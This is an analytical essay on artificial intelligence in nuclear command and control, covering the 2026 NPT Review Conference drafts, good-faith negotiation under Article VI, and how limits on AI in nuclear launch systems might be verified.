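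AI could also slow a crisis down by settling doubtful warnings sooner or by helping leaders talk to each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it somewhat likely that AI will weaken states' ability to calm a crisis, mainly because of AI-generated disinformation. It adds that better warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse this effect if states introduce them in time. That seems a fair summary, but there is little direct evidence on the question.

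The most extreme response to a lack of time is to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and accepts that a machine could decide more rationally than a person. But speed also removes the chance to correct a mistake, and a city would not recover from a mistaken nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market later recovered.

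### Automated threats

A government might also automate the decision to launch in order to frighten its opponents. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine seems to give up the option of backing down. The Soviet Perimeter system had a defensive purpose, but the same technique could support an invasion.

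In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public. They asked them to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read a vague Russian warning against the use of missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Half were told that President Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that an AI system would launch automatically.

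Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more cautious, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of the British parliament, with wording that put less stress on the computer's control. They found at least some evidence of an advantage for automated threats in all three groups, but describe it as somewhat inconsistent.

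The experiment probably makes automation look more useful than it would be. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and an opponent might suspect a hidden way to turn the system off. Leaders might also fear losing control of their own weapons.

Still, the results matter for the arms race as well as the risk of war. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats made the public more willing to increase defence spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the 2023 study, automation made no significant further difference to these views, so it was the nuclear threat that hardened them, not the AI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that states may nevertheless be tempted to build automated systems for coercion.

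### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

A nuclear-armed state feels fairly safe from a surprise attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. This is why states put missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around. If AI helped an opponent find these missiles, the state might fear losing them in a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such tracking would make preventive strikes more feasible, and that all nuclear powers would then have to assume a greater risk of losing their forces.

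Submarines will probably be the last nuclear forces to become vulnerable. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. But modern submarines are very quiet, the sea is full of other noise, and differences in temperature and salinity bend sound away from the listener. AI can pick out a submarine's faint sound in a recording only if that sound reached the microphone.

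A submarine also keeps moving after someone finds it. Even at a slow five knots, it could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of that spot a day later, an area of more than 150,000 square kilometres. An attacker would have to track every submarine at sea at the same time and destroy them nearly at once. Suppose a country has four at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. There is still about one chance in three that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

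Mobile missiles on land are easier to find, because satellites can photograph roads and garages and radar satellites can see through cloud. AI can search far more of these images than human analysts can. The defender can use tunnels and decoys or move the missiles more often. Long gaps between satellite passes protect the missiles better than any of these measures, but the gaps shrink as states launch more satellites.

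Using AI to track submarines and other mobile forces is dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a rival cannot inspect the software and may assume that it does. The rival could respond by building more missiles, keeping them ready to launch on warning, or giving local commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The last two would make an accidental war more likely. Some of the same fear would exist without AI, since better satellites and more accurate missiles also threaten mobile forces.

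### Does AI drive the arms race?

The nuclear-armed states are clearly building new weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (August 2026) expect China to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and describe new Russian delivery systems designed to evade missile defences. It is much less clear whether AI is causing any of this.

Most of the known programmes have explanations other than AI. The United States is replacing missiles and submarines that are wearing out. Russia announced Poseidon in 2018 in response to missile defences. Outside analysts found large new fields of Chinese missile silos in 2021. A country that worried mainly about AI tracking would be unlikely to choose silos, which are easy to find in satellite photographs. But a large number of silos gives an attacker more targets to hit, so fear of a first strike may still have been part of the reason.

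Sometimes new weapons lead to the use of AI, rather than the reverse. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States may need an automated response system because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave people too little time to respond. If a government followed their advice, its use of AI would be a result of the arms race, although a rival might then respond by building something new.

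Better evidence could separate a race that AI drives from one that it merely accompanies:

| Evidence | AI is driving the building | AI only accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A state changes its plans after learning of a rival's AI | The plans came before the AI |
| Kind of weapon | Decoys, tunnels, quieter submarines and more mobile launchers | Weapons meant to beat missile defences or replace old stock |
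| Planning documents | Officials name AI tracking or faster targeting as a reason | Officials give other reasons, and would do so without AI |
| Response to limits | A state delays or cuts weapons when its rival limits AI | The programme continues unchanged |

None of these kinds of evidence is conclusive alone. A navy might want quieter submarines for several reasons, and officials may blame a rival's AI to get funding for something they already wanted. Planning documents would probably be the most informative, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. Evidence about limits on AI is still scarce because nuclear-armed states have agreed only on non-binding statements about human control, such as the one by Biden and Xi in November 2024.

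There is more reason to think that states are competing over AI itself. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional forces and nuclear command systems. But in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June follow-up to their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp (2026) rank nuclear uses below intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work among the Pentagon's priorities for AI. They also see modest progress on human control, mainly the statement by Biden and Xi.

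The two accounts are partly compatible, because Kimball includes conventional forces and Scharre and Depp describe only one country's priorities. Their report weakens the claim that the United States is rushing AI into nuclear command. It is less reassuring about the wider risk, because AI adopted for conventional war can still speed up a crisis or make a rival fear for its own missiles.

If states can race by improving their weapons as well as by adding more, competition over AI could fall under Article VI even if nobody builds an extra warhead because of it. Anyone making this argument would still have to show that states are adopting these systems in response to one another. If the Pentagon bought a new warning tool to replace a failing one, and would have done so whatever China did, that purchase would be poor evidence of a race.

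## Whether the nuclear-weapon states are negotiating

Every reading of Article VI requires the five nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations, whatever AI does to the arms race. When the Review Conference ended in May 2026, the United States was not negotiating with Russia or any other nuclear-armed state to limit or reduce their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). But the five do make each other offers, and good faith depends partly on what they offer and how they respond.

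### After New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries with no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative noted in its working paper that no binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states now covers the size or deployment of their arsenals.

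Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Russia and China were still urging Washington at the Review Conference to consider this offer and to explore a follow-on agreement.

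SIPRI estimates that in January 2025 Russia had about 5,460 warheads, the United States 5,180, China 600, France 290 and the United Kingdom 225. Russia and the United States together held nearly nine-tenths of the world total of about 12,240. According to the Arms Control Association, SIPRI finds in its 2026 yearbook that the world total probably fell again during 2025, but that active stockpiles and the number of deployed warheads grew. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so it can fall while the forces available for use expand.

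By the same account, China deployed between 24 and 34 more missiles during 2025 and has begun keeping some silo missiles at heightened readiness. It is also improving its ability to launch on warning. France is enlarging its arsenal, and in March 2026 it announced a strategy of "forward" deterrence under which it could temporarily send nuclear strike aircraft abroad. By June, ten NATO countries were consulting France about supporting its nuclear forces or had said they intended to.

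### Offers and refusals

During the conference's first week, the United States said it had recently given the other four nuclear-weapon states concrete proposals on transparency, risk reduction and confidence-building, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). It described the proposals only in general terms. A joint statement with France and the United Kingdom gave two examples of what multilateral talks could produce: a system for announcing missile and space launches, and better monitoring of nuclear tests. Neither would reduce the number of warheads, though the three governments said such measures would prepare the way for "further arrangements". The United States also said that President Trump wants any future arms control agreement to include both Russia and China.

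China refused the talks. Its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, accused the United States of trying to pass on its "special and primary responsibilities as the country with the largest nuclear arsenal". SIPRI estimates that Russia's arsenal is slightly larger, but that each is more than eight times the size of China's. In 2024, China proposed a treaty in which the five nuclear-weapon states would promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. The other four have not taken up the proposal.

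Russia supported a follow-on to New START during the conference, but soon afterwards its deputy foreign minister, Ryabkov, ruled out arms control talks for the time being. A new treaty would require talks, but Putin's offer to keep to the old limits for a year would not, so Russia could refuse talks without withdrawing the offer.

The five nuclear-weapon states already have a forum for discussing confidence-building and disarmament, the P5 process. It began in 2009 under British leadership and has a rotating chair, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The United Kingdom, France and the United States are due to chair it one after another and have promised to seek "new momentum" there. New Zealand told the conference that these three talk to each other often and that the United States and Russia have long-standing channels. It urged China and the United States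 to stop arguing over the format and agenda of talks.

Trump told reporters on 15 May that during his visit to Beijing he had also discussed "denuclearization" with China's president, Xi Jinping. He said the response was "very positive", though China made no commitments. He expected to meet Xi three more times in 2026. It is unclear whether those meetings have led to any negotiations, and a conversation between presidents is much less concrete than a proposal that officials could work on.

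### Five drafts

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the Review Conference, circulated a first draft of the outcome document on 6 May, followed by four revisions. Two anonymous comparisons, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* and a sequel with the same title, quote the first three texts at length. Both appear on the website of the AI system Claude, where they are labelled unverified. They are not official texts, but their quotations are probably accurate, because the wording matches several shorter quotations from the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

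| Draft | On negotiations | On AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | The United States and Russia should "commence negotiations on a successor to New START" | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; states should engage "with a view to agreeing measures" on emerging technologies |
| Revision 1, 13 May | The five should "pursue ways to multilateralize future arms control frameworks"; Washington and Moscow should keep New START's limits meanwhile | Human control and involvement "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons"; first mention of AI in the paragraph |
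| Revision 2, 17 May | The five should "engage, including in dialogue", to help discussion of future frameworks; New START's limits stay in the text | Control must be "full and effective"; new words on the benefits of technology; entanglement removed |
| Revision 3, 21 May | No reference to New START | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Revision 4, final | "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" | No demand for human control |

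The first draft would have called on two named countries to start negotiating a particular treaty, while the last draft called for dialogue that might help later discussions. The last draft still referred to the obligations in Article VI, but Flatoff and Kimball report that many non-nuclear-weapon states were unhappy that it did not commit the five nuclear-weapon states to resume negotiations urgently.

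The conference could not have amended Article VI by adopting this text. But a nuclear-weapon state accused of failing to negotiate could have cited the text as evidence that all the parties were satisfied with dialogue for now.

Viet also removed a phrase close to the International Court of Justice's 1996 wording. In the first draft, the parties' obligation included bringing "to a conclusion" negotiations on general and complete disarmament. The Court had used those words about nuclear disarmament. In the first revision, Viet returned to the treaty's own language and added the lack of progress on good-faith negotiations to the reasons why Article VI's objectives remained unfulfilled. Those reasons already included the "ongoing qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". That phrase would have helped anyone arguing that Article VI covers more than the number of weapons, but Viet later dropped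 it.

Some of the disagreement was about what kind of treaty the NPT is. On 18 May, Russia asked Viet to stop describing it as the cornerstone of a disarmament regime, because in Russia's view the treaty creates a regime only for non-proliferation. Russia proposed returning to Viet's original wording, "the foundation for the pursuit of nuclear disarmament". China supported the proposal, while Mexico and South Africa preferred to keep the reference to disarmament where it was, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

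### Who opposed the AI language

The demand for human control disappeared from the draft text between 17 and 21 May. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. This is plausible because Russia had earlier objected to General Assembly resolution 80/23. The United States, the United Kingdom and France reaffirmed human control at the conference and said that the ultimate decision to use nuclear weapons "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence".

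But those three governments had also voted against the resolution, partly because of how it treated AI's benefits. Viet's second revision added a clause about the benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation, which suggests he was trying to satisfy more than one government. Elbahtimy expected the later deletion to ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name any.

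The deletion may also have had less to do with AI than it seems. Elbahtimy counts 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision and 45 in the third, so Viet cut about half the document. At the same time, he softened other measures on nuclear risk, changing a request that the five nuclear-weapon states "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" to one that they "explore voluntary measures". Russia may have been the only open opponent of the early AI language, but this is unconfirmed and would not prove that Russia alone caused the deletion.

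Many states had wanted to keep the language. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many supported the first draft's call for human control, and that several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. That is a fair description of the outcome, although the subject had been in the drafts for about two weeks.

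### Why the conference failed

The immediate cause of the failure was a sentence in the final draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage about American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption, so no state formally blocked it.

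Sethi and Samudra (2026) note in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* how quickly people blamed the failure on that one paragraph. Viet himself said there were difficulties in more than one section. Still, the United States said it had been prepared to accept the final draft, and Russia regretted that Viet had not presented it for adoption. The two previous conferences also ended in disputes over other subjects, in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The failure to adopt a document is therefore weak evidence that anyone negotiated in bad faith on disarmament.

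Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together during the drafting to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their nuclear weapons. They reported from the conference, but they work for an organisation that campaigns for arms control, and Elbahtimy notes that the plenary sessions were closed by the time of the third revision. If Flatoff and Kimball are right, the five states cooperated to weaken the text while disagreeing about almost everything else.

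The United States did try to save one useful part of the document. Under the final draft, the next conference would have held structured discussions of each nuclear-weapon state's national report. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on strengthening the review process as a separate decision, according to the United Nations. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it, and China objected to taking one part out of a package. The next Review Conference is in 2031.

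### Good faith, state by state

China comes closest to refusing to talk. In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), China says it has always supported the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Its argument that the countries with far more warheads should cut first is reasonable, but Article VI does not let states with smaller arsenals wait, and China could make the argument in the talks it has declined to join. China has turned down one American format but has proposed negotiations on no first use, so its conduct falls short of the "systematic refusals" described in *Lake Lanoux*. Still, its stated refusal to join any negotiations aimed at curtailing its defence capabilities is hard to defend while its arsenal is growing, because it excludes almost every agreement that Article VI could produce.

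The United States is proposing terms that others will not accept. It points to the thousands of weapons it has eliminated since the 1990s, its moratorium on making nuclear material for weapons, and its published stockpile figures, most recently from September 2023. Most of this shows restraint or openness rather than negotiation. Its case for a different kind of treaty is stronger, because New START did not cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons and placed no limits on China.

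Under the *North Sea* test, the question is how far the United States would modify its position if China stayed out of the talks. It could negotiate with Russia alone, or offer China a treaty that did not require equal numbers. If it rejected both, its insistence on including China would have much the same effect as a refusal to negotiate. Russia also offered to keep some limits in place while the larger talks were arranged. The United States was entitled to decline, but a court would expect an explanation or a counter-offer.

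Russia's record is inconsistent. Its one-year offer was specific and would have limited both Russian and American forces, which is more than any of the other four states proposed at the conference. However, Russia had suspended the treaty whose limits it wanted to preserve, and it has since made talks depend on better conditions, blaming American policy for the current ones. This argument might justify delay after a particular hostile act, but it becomes less convincing the longer Russia goes without saying what would have to change.

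The United Kingdom and France mostly talk without changing their positions. They take part in the P5 process, and they submitted national reports and discussed them publicly at the conference. With the United States, they asked all five nuclear-weapon states to engage in good faith on Article VI, but their joint statement did not offer to limit British or French forces. Both countries have smaller arsenals than China and could use its argument about size with even more justification, though the same reply applies to them. France's case is harder to make because it is increasing its arsenal. Reaching Critical Will complains that France condemned China for doing the same.

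Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can blame the lack of negotiations on another government's refusal, and courts presume that states act in good faith. A complaint against one state would therefore have to focus on what that state could have done without the others' agreement, such as attending talks, answering an offer or offering to negotiate over some of its own weapons.

### Negotiations on AI

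There is no public sign that any of the five nuclear-weapon states has proposed negotiating limits on AI in nuclear command. The American proposals to the other four might cover this, but the examples in the joint statement concerned missile launches and nuclear tests. The statement's passage on AI reaffirms a policy and contains no request for China or Russia to agree to anything.

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more. Costa Rica told the conference that preserving human control over nuclear use was a legal obligation, though it based this on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and not on Article VI. It also asked the parties to agree on concrete measures where emerging technologies add to nuclear risk. South Korea wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control. Viet's early wording, which asked states to engage with a view to agreeing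 measures, was the closest the conference came to a proposal for negotiations.

Opposing that wording would be weak evidence of bad faith. A government can object to a sentence in a conference document because it considers a term unclear or the list of risks one-sided, and still be willing to discuss the subject elsewhere. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has formally invited the five states to negotiate on AI, so they have not refused such an invitation either.

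The United Kingdom, France or the United States could send a proposal on AI while chairing the P5 process. If China replied that the definitions needed work and offered its own, it would be negotiating. Refusing without giving reasons would count against a state's good faith, and repeated refusal would count more heavily. But AI is only one of many subjects on which the five could negotiate. A state that refused to discuss AI but was making real progress on cutting warheads would have a good defence against a charge of bad faith, though none of the five is making such progress at present.

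## Whether limits on AI in nuclear weapons can be verified

If one of the five nuclear-weapon states proposed limits on AI in nuclear command, the others would ask how to verify them. American governments have usually wanted treaties to be "effectively verifiable". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, this means detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A treaty can meet that standard even if minor cheating goes unnoticed. New START, which expired in February 2026, shows what two hostile governments could verify when the limits applied to missiles and bombers.

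### How inspectors checked New START

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on the number, type and location of their strategic missiles, launchers and bombers, and on how many warheads each deployed missile carried. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. When a missile moved or changed status, its owner notified the other side.

Inspectors then compared the data with the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could make eighteen short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect one warhead on its way down. The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still count them, so it could prove the number of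 warheads without revealing their design.

Mobile missiles were harder to track, so Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new one left the Votkinsk factory. American satellites could then watch it leave. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that these notices worked together with the identifying numbers, location data and base visits. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The State Department (2023) said most notifications were useful mainly for verification, especially when combined with inspections.

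Occasional visits were enough because a country would have had to cheat on many missiles to gain much. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile in the first year, and more than a 99 per cent chance within five years. If the country cheated on only two or three missiles, it would probably escape notice but gain very little.

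Even so, Americans disagreed about whether the checks were adequate. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* likened them to a Potemkin village and criticized the treaty for dropping the continuous monitoring of mobile missile production required by START I, its 1991 predecessor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the 18 inspections were equivalent to 28 under START I and had to cover only 35 sites instead of 70.

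New START was also easier to verify because it put few limits on the quality of weapons. Both countries could modernise their forces within its limits. START I had required them to share most of their telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, partly so that each could monitor the other's new missiles. New START did not restrict new types of missile, so its negotiators settled for data on up to five tests a year. Limits on AI would be limits on quality, and those have usually required more disclosure to verify.

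### Why software is harder to check

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether a warning centre's computers follow rules written in the 1980s or run a neural network. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that visiting the building would not help much either. An inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

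Software is also easy to change. A technician can install a new program in minutes and restore the old one before the next inspection, whereas adding a warhead to a missile takes a crew, a crane and several hours at a known site.

Training very large AI models leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power and cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how the United States and China might monitor such training. But a warning or planning tool may be much smaller. The armed forces could train it in an ordinary data centre and run it on a few servers in a command post that is already full of computers.

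Civilian uses of AI make limits even harder to verify. Daley describes work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one purpose and stands apart from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI is much more like the fermenter, since a model that finds lorries in satellite photographs for a logistics company could, with some retraining, find missile launchers.

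Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle to verification. Someone who understood a country's nuclear command system well enough to confirm that people controlled it might also know how to disable it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states also still lack shared definitions of the human control they would be verifying.

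Lin's conclusion seems right for a ban on AI in early warning or targeting, where compliance depends on what the code does. It is less convincing for rules about which machines are connected and where a person has to act, because inspectors can see the cables and the operators' desks. His argument is also mainly about AI that would help a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces. A government has a strong reason to cheat on limits on that kind of AI, but much less reason to cheat on a rule that stops a machine from launching the government's own weapons.

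Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons real but often overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete with every new model. This argument addresses the concern about the pace of change, but not how an inspector could verify compliance by examining a server.

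### One rule worked through

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might be a rule that no AI output may reach the launch-order channel (the equipment that composes, authenticates and sends launch orders) unless an authorised person has seen the output and deliberately approved it.

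Two states adopting this rule would immediately need to agree on an exception for message routing. Communications software may use machine learning to route messages around damaged equipment. Each choice of route is an AI output inside the channel, but neither state would want an officer to have to approve every change during an attack. The two states could exempt routing and ban AI from starting, writing or altering an order.

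Each state would then declare:

- the sites where its equipment composes or sends launch orders;
- every data connection into that equipment;
- the AI systems that supply information to the people at those sites;
- the post held by the person who must approve an order.

They would also promise to notify each other of changes, as they did under New START.

At a declared site, an inspector could trace the cable from the warning system to confirm that it ends at an officer's screen and does not continue to the equipment that sends orders. The inspector could also put tamper-evident seals on unused sockets. The host might feed a simulated attack into the warning system to show that no order goes out until the officer acts.

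The host would refuse to show much more than this. Its code, message formats and authentication procedures could help an enemy forge an order, and a full map of the network or the locations of backup command posts could help an enemy cut the leader off from the nuclear forces. An inspector would therefore see very little of a command system as large as the American one.

Suppose a technician updates the software a week after the inspection. The old program waited indefinitely for the officer's approval, but the new one sends a prepared order if the officer does not respond within sixty seconds. An order no longer requires human approval, even though the cables, screens and seals are exactly as the inspector left them.

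The inspector could guard against this by recording a hash, a short string calculated from the code. A different hash at the next visit would show that the software had changed, though not how. But the host also has to fix security flaws, so the hash would often change for innocent reasons. If the two states froze the software between visits, they would leave known flaws open to hackers. The inspector would also need to trust the machine that calculated the hash.

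Random visits would help less than they did with missiles, because a single forbidden connection is enough to break the rule. If a state declared 40 connections and altered one, inspectors who visited four at random each year would have a 10 per cent chance of checking the altered one in any year and about a 41 per cent chance over five years. They would have no chance of finding a connection that the state had not declared.

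After a successful visit, the inspector could be fairly sure that a person had to approve orders at that site on that day. Confidence would fall with every later update and would be low for sites the inspector had never visited. An inspection also could not show whether the officer would think about the machine's output in a real crisis or simply approve it.

The rule is not effectively verifiable by the American standard, because one hidden connection could matter a great deal and might never be found. The rule would still give each state some evidence it does not have now. It would also make cheating more awkward, because engineers and officers at a declared site would know that the equipment violated an agreement.

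### The transparency paradox

As the host's refusals in this example show, access that reassures one side can endanger the other. The phrase "transparency paradox," from the title of José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's December 2025 article on nuclear command in Arms Control Today, fits this problem well. Kimball cites the article for further discussion of his proposals, which include keeping AI physically disconnected from launch authority. Physical disconnection would ease the problem somewhat, because a state can show an inspector a gap in the wiring without showing any code.

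Daley takes his version of the problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they would in a command centre that is allowed to use AI for maintenance but not for writing orders.

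Better technology does not necessarily make these limits easier to verify. Daley points out that methods for detecting violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, and that a state has to worry about what its rival's future AI might find in records collected today. A state that fears this will disclose less. Its rival then becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

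Daley thinks governents can slow this cycle through what he calls filterability, which means that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning much else, and the state can check what they collected and kept. The covers on re-entry vehicles did this very well under New START. Nobody has found an equally simple equivalent for software, and Daley says it is still conjecture that monitoring large AI systems could work this way against a hostile state.

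Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement can cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

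### Six options

Governments could choose among several measures that are much less intrusive than opening their code to inspectors. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What it would prove | What it would reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government is willing to promise in public | Almost nothing secret | In use |
| Exchanges on testing and failures | That a state tests its systems, and roughly how | Possibly weak points that an enemy could exploit | Feasible now, but needs a forum |
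| National fail-safe reviews | To other states, only that a review took place | Little, if the findings stay secret | Method exists, but needs adapting to AI |
| Physical separation | That no cable connects AI to launch equipment at a declared site | Part of the layout of a command post | Equipment exists, but inspection rules do not |
| Observed exercises | That people made the decisions in one rehearsal | Procedures and speed of response | Familiar for conventional forces, but not for nuclear command |
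| Technical attestation | That a particular chip ran particular code | Perhaps very little, in theory | Research |

Published doctrine is useful mainly because other governments, and a country's own parliament and officers, can compare it with later conduct. But it can contain very little detail. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British defence ministry answered that research to identify and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. Su and colleagues would like all nuclear-armed states to publish fuller declarations, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council. They also report that some non-nuclear-weapon states are wary of such declarations, because a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use might seem to legitimise such decisions.

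States would learn more from exchanges on testing. A government could explain how it measures false alarms, or what it does when a model fails a test, without handing over the model. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret military programme. Failures are more sensitive. If a state disclosed that a certain kind of cloud causes errors in its warning system, an enemy could learn how to trigger a false alarm or hide a launch. States might therefore begin by sharing failures they have already corrected.

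These exchanges would need a forum. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) reports that the United States tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023. Su and colleagues suggest using the REAIM summits or the working groups of the American CEND initiative. Kimball's standing group of government experts would be better suited to regular reports, but it would first have to be created.

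A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues refer to an American review in 2022 and say that future reviews should cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also points out that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

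Such a review proves little to a rival, which would have to take the results on trust. But it may improve safety more than any other measure in the table, because the reviewers can see the code. A country also benefits from its own review even if no other country conducts one. Kimball has also proposed independent audits in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Auditors from the country concerned who had security clearance could publish the scope of their work and keep the findings secret.

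Physically separating AI systems from nuclear command systems is the most promising measure that an outsider could partly check. Engineers already use one-way devices that let data leave a network but not enter it, and an inspector can understand how one works without seeing the data. But people can still carry AI output between separated systems, as when an officer reads an AI assessment on one screen and types an order into another.

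Exercises could show how officers behave when the AI is wrong. The United States said in 2023 that it was still notifying Russia of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement, which offers some precedent for openness. Inviting foreign observers into a command post would go much further, and the host could rehearse the exercise until everyone performed perfectly. Shanahan, the retired general, considers exercises crucial but insufficient, and cautions in his article for the Arms Control Association that no simulation captures the whole command system in a crisis.

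Technical attestation relies on cryptography. A chip can sign a record of the code it has run, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about the code is true without revealing the code. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks, but that this does not show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. No government would put a rival's chip in its launch network, and the rival would not trust a chip made by that government. Even a perfect chip could not show what other computers were running.

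These proposals are at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley to list specific options for AI safety in nuclear operations. A realistic first agreement might combine published rules, exchanges on testing and a promise by each state to conduct its own fail-safe review. Inspections of physical separation could follow if the states first practised them on a mock command post that contained no secrets.

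### Agreements without full verification

States have often accepted arms agreements that they could not fully verify, with very mixed results. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries made most of the withdrawals, though the United States later complained that Russia had not finished. The two governments wanted to remove many of these weapons anyway, because they worried about keeping them safe as the Soviet Union broke up.

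The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the clearest example of how unverified limits can fail. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no standing verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders thought a secret stock of these weapons would be valuable, and the work was easy to hide inside ordinary laboratories.

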